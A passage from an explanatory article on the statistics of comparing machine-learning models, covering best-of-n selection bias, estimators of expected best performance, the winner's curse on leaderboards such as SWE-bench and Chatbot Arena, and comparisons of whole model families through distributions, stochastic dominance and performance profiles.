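F(x)ⁿ.

Suppose that 90% of models with a given architecture score below 86%. The best of 5 such models will score below 86% with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The best of 50 will score below it only 0.5% of the time, even though the architecture is the same.

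Differentiating F(x)ⁿ gives the probability density of the best score, n f(x) F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where f is the density of a single score. The expected best-of-n is the average of x under this density:

E[best of n] = ∫ x · n f(x) F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this comes to μ + σeₙ, where eₙ depends only on n:

| Models trained (n) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean (eₙ) |
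|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Each additional model raises the expected best score, though by less than the one before. The best of 1,000 settings will on average beat the best of 100 by 0.73 standard deviations, even if both sets come from the same model family.

This formula describes the score that the team used to choose the winner. The score of interest is usually the winner's score on the test set, which rises less because validation scores predict test scores imperfectly. If the two have a correlation of ρ, a model that is one standard deviation above average in validation will on average be ρ standard deviations above average in the test. For normal scores, the expected test score of the validation winner is therefore

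μ_test + ρ σ_test eₙ.

The effect can be as large as a published improvement. Suppose two architectures are equally good, test scores within each have a standard deviation of 2 points, and ρ is 0.83. A team that trains ten models of one and a single model of the other should expect a gap of 0.83 × 2 × 1.54, or 2.6 points, which is nearly all of A's lead over B.

### How large the effect was in practice

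Bajgar and colleagues measured these quantities on two networks that were well known at the time. They trained ResNet, an image classifier, 74 times on the CIFAR-100 image test with fixed hyperparameters. They trained the AS Reader, which fills in missing words in passages from children's books, 370 times in the same way. They then compared the spread of the scores with the gaps between successive published results on each test:

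| | ResNet | AS Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range (width of the middle half of scores) | 0.98 points | 1.20 points |
| Median gap between neighbouring published results | 0.86 points | 1.15 points |

Rerunning one network thus changed its score by about as much as the typical published advance. More than ten papers had reported results on the Children's Book Test, but none used a significance test or a confidence interval to account for this variation. Most gave only the score of the best single model, without the number of models trained.

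The researchers also trained the AS Reader 197 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters, which widened the interquartile range to 2.9 points. The expected test score of the model with the best validation score rose from 61.3% with one run to 63.3% with five and 63.5% with twenty. A team that trained five models would therefore, on average, have appeared to beat a team that trained one by 2 points, even with the same architecture. The formula for normally distributed scores is close for five runs, predicting about 63.4%, but too high for twenty, predicting 64.6%. The real distribution had a long tail of poor models and few very good ones, so extra runs helped little after the first five.

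Choosing among random seeds had almost no effect. With fixed hyperparameters, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was only 0.10 for ResNet and 0.18 for the AS Reader, similar to the low figures that Reimers and Gurevych found. With these correlations, the formula gives a gain of less than 0.2 points from picking the best of five seeds. With random hyperparameters, the correlation was 0.83. A bad learning rate hurts a model's performance on any data, while differences between seeds are small enough for the sampling error of a validation set to hide them. Readers of a best-of-n score therefore need to know what varied among the n models as well as how many there were.

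Bajgar and colleagues propose that researchers report the expected best-of-n for a stated n, instead of the best score they observed. The most useful n is the number of models a practitioner would train before choosing one. They used 5 because the AS Reader took about two hours to train, so someone could train five models overnight. They concede that researchers could pick whichever n makes their model look best, but expect each field to settle on a convention.

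### Estimating the expected best-of-n

To estimate the expected best-of-n, a researcher trains m models, where m is at least n and preferably much larger, and ranks them from worst to best by validation score. If xⱼ is the test score of the model in place j, the estimate from Bajgar and colleagues is

Σⱼ [ (j/m)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/m)ⁿ ] xⱼ.

The bracket is the probability that model j is the best of n models drawn at random, with replacement, from the m available. The estimate is a weighted average that gives the most weight to the models with the highest validation scores.

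Suppose that four runs have test scores of 60, 61, 62 and 63, in order of their validation scores, and the aim is to estimate the expected best-of-2. The weights depend on whether the same run can come up twice:

| Place in validation | Test score | Weight with replacement | Weight without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 60 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 2 | 61 | 3/16 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 62 | 5/16 | 2/6 |
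| 4 (best) | 63 | 7/16 | 3/6 |
| **Estimate** | | **62.125** | **62.33** |

Drawing two of four runs with replacement gives 16 equally likely ordered pairs. Four of them contain the same run twice, which makes them best-of-1 draws and lowers the estimate. Without replacement, all six possible pairs contain two different runs.

This difference led to a dispute. *Show Your Work* had recommended the with-replacement formula for validation scores, plotted as a curve over n so that readers can see which architecture is best at each budget. In one of its examples, logistic regression had a higher expected best score than a convolutional neural network for budgets of up to 10 trials, and a lower one for larger budgets.

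Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this formula's estimate is too low on average whenever n is more than 1 and the scores vary, and that the without-replacement version is unbiased. The bias does not cancel in a comparison of two architectures, because it is larger for the one whose scores vary more. In a simulation based on real results, they compared an LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence, with a simpler network that was easier to tune. With 25 runs of each and n between 20 and 25, the with-replacement estimates favored the simpler network on average, although the LSTM was truly better.

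They also tested percentile bootstrap intervals for the expected best. With 50 runs, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20. Resampling cannot produce a better run than the best one already found.

In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accepted that their with-replacement estimate is biased, but defended it because it varies less from one set of runs to the next than the unbiased, without-replacement estimate. In a simulation with 30 runs, the with-replacement estimate had the lowest mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance. They then drew sets of 15 to 30 runs from 100 real runs each of a convolutional network and a simpler linear model. The unbiased estimate ranked the linear model first more often than the with-replacement estimate did, contrary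 to the result from all 100 runs.

That last experiment set n equal to the number of runs, m, which is the hardest case for the unbiased estimate because the estimate is then just the best score observed. In the example with four runs, the best-of-4 estimate would be 63, while the with-replacement formula gives 62.6. Tang and colleagues also found their wrong ranking where n was close to m. With 100 runs, the two formulas gave very similar curves, so the choice between them matters little for a researcher who trains several times as many models as n. If that takes too much compute, the with-replacement estimate varies less, but it is biased downward, which can make a new model look better than it should when the baseline's scores vary more.

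### When the same data choose and report

The procedure for A and B uses validation items to choose each winner and test items to score it. Choosing and scoring on the same items would make the winner's score too high on average. Each score is a model's expected performance plus an error due to the particular items, and a model is more likely to finish first if its error is positive. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

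Suppose ten equally good models take the same 1,000-item test, each with a standard error of 1.11 points. If their errors were independent, the top score would overstate the winner's expected performance by 1.54 × 1.11, or 1.7 points, on average. But models tend to fail on the same items, and this shared error moves all their scores together without affecting the ranking. If every pair of models has the correlation of 0.63 found for A and B, the overstatement falls to 1.54 × 1.11 × √(1 − 0.63), or 1.0 point.

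*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) describes a common form of the mistake. A researcher tests an algorithm with various hyperparameters and reports that the best result is above a baseline, but the algorithm then performs worse than expected on similar problems. Cross-validation, which chooses hyperparameters on part of the data and scores them on the rest, does not, on average, overestimate the best achievable performance.

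Measuring the winner on fresh data is the simplest correction, but if the total amount of data is fixed, it leaves less data for choosing the winner. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, study the problem using a trial of job-training programmes at 13 US sites, only one of which showed a large benefit. In simulations based on the trial, the ordinary estimate for the winning site was too high about 85% of the time, and 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. Choosing the site on half the data and measuring it on the other half removed the bias, but it led to worse choices, which reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by more than 25%.

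Andrews and colleagues instead correct the interval, so that all the data can be used both to pick the winner and to estimate its performance. Their conditional interval is calculated given which option won, and allows for the fact that this option would not have won with a much lower estimate. It is valid for whichever option won, but it can be very wide. A projection interval covers the winner because it is wide enough to cover all the options at once. They recommend a hybrid of the two as the default. For neighbourhoods chosen by children's later incomes, the average interval was 1.1 percentile points wide with the ordinary method, 3.6 with the hybrid and 21.5 with the conditional method.

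Correcting for the winner's curse may change little if the winner is far ahead. On the real job-training data, the corrected results were similar to the ordinary ones, so the winner's curse alone could not explain why a later attempt to replicate the programme failed. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, report shorter intervals than existing approaches give and name the top-ranked models on leaderboards as one application.

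### How much leaderboards overstate their leaders

A public leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a test and then reports the same scores, so it has this bias by design. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for 14 current benchmarks, using a version of the bootstrap that draws fewer items than the test contains. For SWE-bench Verified, the test with 500 software-repair tasks, it works as follows:

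1. Draw 268 tasks with replacement and rank all the entries by their scores on them.
2. Take the winner's score on the 268 tasks and subtract its score on all 500.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), because luck has a smaller effect on a 500-task test than on a 268-task one.
5. Subtract the result from the top score on the leaderboard.

The smaller draws are necessary because an ordinary bootstrap treats the observed gaps between models as real. If two equally good models scored 79% and 78% by luck, the first would usually score higher in full-size resamples. In smaller resamples, chance differences are larger relative to the gap, so the models swap places more often, as equally good models would on new tests.

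The adjustments ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. These are five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 |

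The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025. Seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point adjustment, so by themselves those seven are weak evidence of progress.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark in half 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it. These errors are larger than on a full benchmark because scores on half the tasks are noisier. The proof assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealisation and that the correction may be too large when the real gaps are about the size of the noise. The correction also covers only the models on the leaderboard, so it cannot account for others that a developer tested and never published.

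### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many versions of a model privately on the site and could choose which one to publish. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

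Singh and colleagues used a simulation and an experiment to argue that publishing the best of many versions inflates the score. The simulation is weak evidence, partly because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. In the experiment, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

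LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the size of the simulated effect depended entirely on a variance that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own simulation, with 50 identical versions and 3,000 votes, gave a gain of about 11 points, which it said would shrink towards zero as new votes came in after release. It also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, and that any developer could test several versions under a policy public since March 2024.

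A separate technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the operators' most important point, that some versions of a model are truly better than others and helping a developer find the best one is part of a benchmark's purpose. When a developer picks the best version, only the part of the gain that comes from lucky votes is bias.

A rough calculation reconciles the two sides' figures. If every vote were a coin toss between evenly matched models, a score would have a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The best of 27 identical versions would be about 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and 13 after 3,000. Both figures are far below 100 points and in line with the operators' simulation. They are also close to the 17-point gap that held four other models, so luck alone could move a model several places. The operators are right that the gap between the two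 copies is within the expected noise, but a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from that noise.

New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but the comparison is still unequal, because one developer's entry may be the best of 27 versions and another's the only one it tried. Readers can't see from the leaderboard how many versions each developer tested. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of rejected versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three.

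The operators instead chose to treat some scores as provisional. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the model's score was provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), applies the rule to any score that includes votes from before release, and requires "enough" new votes without giving a number. It still allows developers to test multiple versions and receive the results privately.

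The published model can also differ from the one that earned the score. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). They then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

Hidden versions can affect ordinary benchmarks too. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many unpublished versions a developer could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing. The answer depends on how similar the versions are, because identical versions would all get the same score and trying more of them would not help. For plausible degrees of similarity, 27 versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

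Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average on six benchmarks. They examined 394 cases where one developer's model was directly above another's. Even if the developers had tried no other versions, only three of the leads were significant. One of these, the third-placed model's lead, would no longer be significant if the developer had tried as few as three versions. The top model's lead would remain significant with up to about 17 unreported versions, or eight under more cautious assumptions, but not with 27.

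Outsiders cannot check how many versions a company tried. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number and for a record showing that they fixed the set of candidates before seeing any benchmark results. Without that record the number is of little use, because the correction does not apply if the developer used each result to design the next version.

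## Comparing whole families of trained models

The best model from each architecture is weak evidence about the architectures, because its performance also depends on luck and on how many models each team trained. To learn whether one architecture suits a task better than another, a researcher has to sample models from both families and compare the samples. The sampled models should differ in every hyperparameter that a future user might change. Bethard objected to comparisons that vary only the seed because they cover a single setting of every other hyperparameter.

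### Turning a family into a sample

Naming an architecture is not enough to define a sample of models. A ResNet, for example, is an image classifier in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, and it can have ten layers or a thousand. *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a design space, which is a list of the hyperparameters that can vary and the values each can take. A sampling rule then sets how often each combination comes up.

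Their ResNet design space contains networks with three stages. Each stage has one of 9 depths, from 1 to 24 blocks, and one of 12 widths, from 16 to 256 channels (the number of values a layer computes at each position in the image). That makes 108 options per stage and 108³, or 1,259,712, possible networks. Every network under a size cap has the same chance of being sampled.

Both the hyperparameter ranges and the sampling rule can change which architecture looks better. Suppose one architecture trains well only with learning rates below 0.001, a second trains well only with rates above 0.01, and a researcher samples rates between 0.0001 and 0.1. If every value in that range is equally likely, about 1% of the first architecture's models and 90% of the second's will train well. If the researcher samples on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold step is equally likely, a third of each architecture's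 models will train well.

Radosavovic and colleagues varied only the shape of the networks. They first trained 5,000 models from each of three design spaces with random learning rates and weight decays (a penalty on large weights). The same region of values worked best in all three, so they then fixed both settings. They trained most networks only once. When they retrained two ResNets 100 times each, the gap between the two was large compared with the spread from run to run. Averaging each model's error over two or three runs hardly changed the overall distribution. The random seed can change which of two similar models scores better, but it matters little in a sample of such varied networks.

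### The larger sample usually has the better best model

The researchers trained more than 100,000 models, 25,000 from each of four design spaces, mostly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used this pool to simulate a common unfair comparison, in which a new method receives more effort than the baseline. They drew 100 models from the ResNet space to represent the baseline and 1,000 from the same space to represent the new method. In 90% of 5,000 trials, the larger set contained the model with the lowest error. Anyone who compared only the best model from each set would usually have concluded that the new method was better.

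The number of models in each set is enough to predict this result. If all 1,100 models are random draws from one space, each is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the best one is in the larger set is 1,000/1,100, or 91%. This calculation doesn't depend on the architecture or the data, and it holds for any metric without ties. The probability would be the same with sets of 10 and 100 models.

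### Comparing two distributions

Radosavovic and colleagues compare all the sampled models instead of the best ones. Their main tool is the empirical distribution function (EDF), which gives the share of sampled models with an error below each level e:

F(e) = (number of models with error below e) / n.

The EDF rises from 0 to 1 as e increases, and a higher curve means a larger share of good models. A larger sample tends to raise the best score, but it only makes the curve less noisy.

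The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures how far apart two such curves are. Its statistic is the largest vertical distance between them:

D = max over e of |F₁(e) − F₂(e)|.

For the sets of 100 and 1,000 ResNets, D was 0.079, meaning that the shares of models below any given error level differed by at most 7.9 percentage points. The p-value was 0.60, so two random samples of these sizes from the same distribution would differ by at least this much 60% of the time.

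Radosavovic and colleagues write that they fail to reject the hypothesis of equal distributions "with high confidence", but a p-value of 0.60 doesn't justify that confidence. With samples of 100 and 1,000 models, the test is significant at 0.05 only if D is at least about 0.14, so it would usually fail to detect a true gap of 0.1. We know the two sets are alike only because the researchers drew them from the same space.

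The test is especially weak at detecting differences among the best models, which developers care about most. If 3% of one family's models have an error below 5%, none of the other's do, and the curves otherwise agree, the largest distance between the curves is 0.03. A gap of that size would need roughly 4,000 models from each family to reach significance.

A significant result also does not show which family is better. For example, if half the models in one family have an error of 6% and half have an error of 10%, while every model in a second family has an error of 8%, D is 0.5, a large difference, but the average error is the same. The first family suits a developer who can train several models and keep the best, while the second suits a developer who can train only one. Researchers have to look at the curves to find the direction of a difference, and often need to know the purpose of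 the comparison too.

### Allowing for model size

Larger networks tend to be more accurate, so a design space with more large networks can look better for that reason alone. The study showed this with two design spaces for ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet that splits some of its layers into parallel groups. ResNeXt-A allowed widths from 16 to 256 and up to 4 groups, while ResNeXt-B allowed widths from 64 to 1,024 and up to 16 groups. ResNeXt-B had the higher curve at every error level, even though both spaces use the same architecture.

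To remove the effect of size, the researchers divided the range of sizes into k equal bins and gave each model a weight:

w = 1 / (k × m),

where m is the number of models in its bin. Each bin then carries the same total weight in both families, and the EDF adds up weights instead of counting models. Suppose that 30% of small networks and 70% of large ones reach some error level, in both families. One family's sample has 80 small networks and 20 large ones, and the other's has 20 small and 80 large. The unweighted shares of good models are 38% and 62%. With two bins, each family's share becomes 50%, and the apparent difference disappears.

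Reweighting removed most of the gap between ResNeXt-A and ResNeXt-B, whether the researchers measured size by the number of weights or by flops (the number of multiply-and-add operations needed to process one image). The small remaining gap may reflect ResNeXt-B's wider networks with more groups.

The correction reduces precision. In the example with 80 small and 20 large networks, the 20 large ones carry half the weight, so the 100 models are only about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones. The method also works only if both families contain networks of similar sizes. Researchers can avoid reweighting by matching sizes in advance. Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, kept only sampled networks that needed between 360 and 400 million flops.

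Whether to control for model size depends on the question. A developer with a fixed memory limit wants the comparison at equal size. But if one architecture can grow larger without becoming unstable, and a developer can use larger models, controlling for size would hide a real advantage.

### How many models a comparison needs

Few researchers can train 25,000 models per family. The 2019 study compared random subsets of models with the full set. The EDF from 10 models was very noisy, the one from 100 was a reasonable approximation, and the one from 1,000 looked the same as the one from 10,000. D between a subset and the full set was about 0.1 with 100 models and began to level off at 1,000. These results are consistent with the binomial formula. If half of a family's models fall below some error level, the standard error of the estimated share is 5 percentage points with 100 models and 1.6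 with 1,000.

The researchers therefore recommend sampling between 100 and 1,000 models per family, though they note that these numbers may differ in other settings. Studying rare models requires larger samples, since only one model in a sample of 100 represents the best 1%.

The study applied the method to neural architecture search, in which a program looks for the best network in a design space. Papers in that field usually credited their gains to better search programs. The study drew about 1,000 random networks from each of five published design spaces, without using the search programs, and compared the curves after adjusting for size. NASNet and AmoebaNet, the earliest spaces, were clearly the worst, and DARTS was the best, with a D of 0.51 between DARTS and NASNet. Some of the gains in later papers may therefore have come from better design spaces. PNAS, for example, dropped five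 operations that the earlier NASNet search never chose.

The ordinary ResNeXt-B space was about as good as DARTS when the researchers matched networks by number of weights (D = 0.09), and slightly worse when they matched them by flops. They then repeated the comparison once on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, without changing the method and with only about 100 models per space. The search spaces ranked in the same order, but they beat ResNeXt by a considerable margin under flop matching.

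Comparisons of single networks were less stable. With the study's default training recipe, a network from the ResNeXt-B space had an error of 4.90%, against 5.21% for the network found by the DARTS program. With the longer and more elaborate recipe from the DARTS paper, the DARTS network did better, with an error of 2.63% against 2.75%. Changing the recipe reduced both networks' errors by more than 2 percentage points, far more than the difference between the networks.

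### When the curves cross

If one family's curve is above the other's everywhere, that family is better for any purpose. But the curves often cross. Among the search spaces, PNAS had more networks with intermediate errors, while ENAS had more of both the best and the worst networks.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) uses the AlgoPerf benchmark to compare four optimisers. The researchers sampled 100 settings for each optimiser and ran them on nine training tasks, from translation to reconstructing MRI scans. A family here is all the settings of one optimiser, with the network for each task held fixed. A setting's score on a task is the time budget divided by the time it takes to reach a target result, or zero if it would take more than twice the budget. The researchers extrapolated the time for runs that stopped short of the target.

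| | DiLoCo | NAdamW | Muon | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters varied | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Settings with an average score of 0.2 or less | 1% | 70% | 71% | 85% |
| Median setting | 0.427 | 0 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Best single setting for all nine tasks | 0.786 | 0.989 | 0.927 | 0.583 |
| Best setting for each task separately | 1.279 | 1.509 | 1.973 | 1.403 |

DiLoCo, which runs a common optimiser in an inner loop and adjusts its progress in an outer loop, has by far the best median result and almost never fails. Muon, which rescales whole matrices of weights at a time, gets the best results when a developer tunes it for each task. NAdamW, a variant of the usual default optimiser, does best when a single setting is used for all nine tasks.

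Which optimiser is best therefore depends on how many settings a developer can try. Kasimbeg and colleagues estimated the expected best score for each tuning budget by drawing random subsets of the 100 settings. DiLoCo led for budgets of up to five settings, and NAdamW and Muon overtook it at larger budgets. On the benchmark's main leaderboard, which scored one submitted setting per entry, the DiLoCo entry came last of 13. Any of three optimisers could reasonably be called the best, depending on which part of the distribution mattered.

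### Stochastic dominance

When the performance curves of two model families don't cross, one family stochastically dominates the other, meaning that its model at every percentile is at least as good as the other's, and better at some. The dominant family then has a higher average and a higher expected best-of-n for every n. The probability that the best of n independently drawn models scores x or less is the probability for a single model raised to the power n, so if the single-model probability is never higher in one family than in the other, the same is true for the best of n.

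Strict dominance is rare in real samples. In *Deep Dominance*, Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019) re-examined 510 comparisons that Reimers and Gurevych had run on word-labelling tasks, with models that varied in seeds and hyperparameters. They found strict dominance in only five (0.98%). The low figure is more striking because the Mann-Whitney test they used checks a weaker condition, that a model from one family usually beats a model from the other. *deep-significance* (2022), a software package for such tests, also treats strict dominance as too demanding to be practical.

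Dror and colleagues propose a relaxed version called almost stochastic order. It measures how much of the difference between two families goes against the overall ordering:

ε = (sum of squared gaps at the percentiles where family 1 is worse) / (sum of squared gaps at all percentiles).

With no violations ε is 0, and with nothing but violations it is 1. Values below 0.5 favour family 1. Suppose that each family has four models with these scores:

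| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 80 | 82 | −2 | 4 |
| Third | 84 | 83 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 86 | 84 | 2 | 4 |
| Best | 87 | 85 | 2 | 4 |

Family 1 is worse only in the top row, so ε is 4/13, or 0.31. The test adds a margin for sampling error, estimated by resampling the scores, and family 1 counts as better if the total is still below 0.5.

This test produced a winner in all 510 comparisons, while a rule that required both a higher average and a smaller standard deviation did so in 49%. Dror and colleagues count the test's decisiveness as a strength. They suggest ignoring results with ε between 0.4 and 0.6, because adding a little random noise to a set of scores rarely pushed ε outside that range. They also split sets of scores at random into halves and found that ε averaged 0.5 between the halves. This check is weaker, because a test that wrongly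 favoured one half or the other each time would have the same average.

Squaring the gaps also gives the worst models a lot of influence. If one model in a thousand trails by 50 points, it adds 2.5 to the average squared gap, while a lead of one point across all the other models adds only about 1. In one comparison, Adam beat RMSprop, another optimiser, with an ε of 0.016, although RMSprop had the higher median (93.49% against 93.19%) and the higher maximum (95.73% against 95.56%). Adam won because fewer of its runs failed badly. In another, training without dropout beat training with it, with an ε of 0.028, although dropout had the higher mean, median and maximum. The worst model with dropout had an F1 of 1%, against 55% for the worst model without it.

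Dror and colleagues defend the verdict against dropout by arguing that a skewed distribution makes the next run hard to predict. That unpredictability matters to a developer who retrains automatically, but a developer who would discard a failed run should prefer dropout.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) adapts the method to rankings. Because no single threshold for ε gives a consistent order among many competitors, it ranks each one by its violations against all the others. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison to language models scored on several metrics at once and proves that a bootstrap is valid for this comparison.

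### Performance profiles

Another way to handle crossings is to plot the whole distribution with its uncertainty and let readers look up the part that matters to them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends this for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, often by playing video games. Each game's scores are rescaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. A performance profile then gives, for each score τ, the share of all runs on all games that scored above τ. Its value at τ = 1 is the share of runs that beat the average human. The profile crosses 50% at the median, and if scores are never negative, the area under it is the mean.

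The shaded band around each profile comes from a bootstrap that resamples runs separately within each game. The games stay fixed, so the band does not show how performance might vary on new games. Pooling the games makes the method usable with few runs. In tests on a set of 26 games, percentile intervals for summary scores were reliable with 10 runs per game but too narrow with 3.

Agarwal and colleagues observe that in benchmarks with many games, one algorithm's profile is rarely above another's at every score. On a large set of Atari games, the profile of the algorithm IQN was above Rainbow's at scores over 2 and below it at lower scores, so IQN had more outstanding runs and Rainbow had more decent ones. For a single number, the researchers favour the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It varies less than the median from one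 set of runs to another. But it discards the top quarter of runs, from which a developer who intends to tune would take the final model.

Profiles built from runs that differ only in their random choices show how training procedures compare. The same plot works for model families if each run uses freshly sampled hyperparameters. A researcher can also include the uncertainty from the test items by adapting the Multi-Bootstrap to draw sampled models instead of seeds.

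AlgoPerf's leaderboard uses an older kind of profile, in which τ is a multiple of the fastest entry's time on each task. A fast new entry can therefore lower the scores of entries that have not changed.

### Who chooses the ranges

The most serious objection to family comparisons is that the researcher chooses the range of settings in each family, and can favour one side through that choice. No range is neutral, and a baseline suffers most when researchers give it settings that suit the new method. *Physics of Language Models* cites new optimisers that supposedly saved 29% to 50% of training. When other researchers tuned the standard optimiser properly, the saving fell to at most 9% for one group of the new optimisers.

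One remedy is to let the people who propose a method choose its search ranges. In AlgoPerf's external-tuning track, each entry includes its own search space, which must be the same for every task, and the organisers sample settings from it. Too wide a range wastes samples, and too narrow a range fails on some tasks. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses an earlier round of the competition, which had different winners under the external-tuning rules and the rules that allow no tuning.

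Kasimbeg and colleagues chose hyperparameter ranges for their own four optimisers that contained good settings for all nine tasks. This was difficult because the best learning rates for one task often barely overlapped with those for another. They acknowledge that random sampling hurts an optimiser with seven hyperparameters more than one with three. They regard this as a disadvantage that users would face too, which is reasonable if users would also tune all seven. If most users would leave four at their defaults, the comparison should do the same.

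"Designing Network Design Spaces" (2020) uses comparisons between families of models to choose the ranges they are sampled from. It starts with a space of about 10¹⁸ image networks, samples 500, and narrows the ranges to match what the good ones have in common. Several rounds of this produced RegNet, a space of about 300 million networks. Its average network was better than the original space's, and its best networks were as good. To avoid tailoring the ranges to one setting, the paper also checks that the ranking of the spaces holds for larger networks, longer training, an extra stage and other types of block. Any family comparison can include a similar check by repeating it with wider or shifted ranges.

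### Nobody deploys a random model

The distribution of a family's performance also shows how much tuning it takes to find a good model. This addresses a second complaint, that a family's average is irrelevant because developers tune their models and throw the bad ones away. In the 2019 study, more than 80% of the ResNets had an error below 8%, compared with about 15% of otherwise identical networks without the connections that add a block's input to its output. To be 95% sure of finding a model that good, a developer would need to try two random ResNets, or 19 random networks without those connections.

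The 2020 paper selected finished models from a family in the same way. At each network size, the researchers tried 25 random settings from the RegNet space, kept the best, and retrained it five times with a longer schedule. The 3.2-billion-flop RegNet had an error of 21.7% on ImageNet, against 23.2% for ResNet-50, a standard network of similar speed. EfficientNet networks had lower error than RegNet at the smallest sizes (24.9% against 25.9%), but RegNet had lower error at the largest size compared (20.1% against 21.5%).

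The same sample of models also gives the expected best-of-n for a developer's tuning budget, provided the researcher publishes every sampled model's scores.

### The cost for large models

Sampling a family of small networks takes little compute. Training 500 CIFAR-10 models took about 250 GPU-hours in 2019, not much more than the 192 needed for one standard ImageNet network. Language models need far more. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* puts one training run of an 8-billion-parameter model at about 40,000 GPU-hours, or $100,000. At that price, sampling 100 such models per architecture would cost $10 million, and sampling 1,000 would cost $100 million.

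*Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the largest published sweep of language models, trained 3,700 models with nearly a million GPU-hours, varying the learning rate, batch size, model size and amount of data. The main experiments used models of at most 1 billion parameters. For a fixed model size and amount of data, the training loss (the model's average prediction error) formed a smooth bowl with a flat bottom when plotted against learning rate and batch size. Formulas fitted to the smaller models predicted settings for a 1-billion-parameter model that gave a loss within 0.1% of the best found by exhaustive search. The sweep was meant to find the best settings for this kind of model, so it did not compare architectures. But the flat bottom suggests that a few learning rates near the best one can stand in for a much larger sample, at least for this hyperparameter.

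*Physics of Language Models* compares four types of language model in 64 training runs. Instead of repeating seeds, it trains each configuration with its two or three best learning rates from an earlier, wider search. One experiment tested Canon layers, which mix information between neighbouring words, in four combinations of model size and training data. In each combination, the worse of the two runs with Canon layers beat the better of the two runs without them, by 0.6 to 1.3 points on an average of 13 benchmarks. If the layers had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of this result would be one in six for a single combination and about one in 1,300 for all four.

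That is good evidence that the layers help at well-tuned learning rates. It gives little information about how the architectures compare at badly chosen settings, or at other depths and widths. The runs also shared one seed and one data order, so they were not fully independent.

Small models are a cheaper way to compare designs if their rankings carry over to large ones. Part of the evidence for Canon layers came from training models with fewer than 100 million parameters on artificial tasks, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. These experiments predicted most of the differences later found between larger models. In ordinary pretraining of 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens (word pieces), variation between seeds had hidden those differences. The same researcher designed the artificial tasks and ran the larger tests, and rankings from small models could still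 fail to carry over for other kinds of changes.

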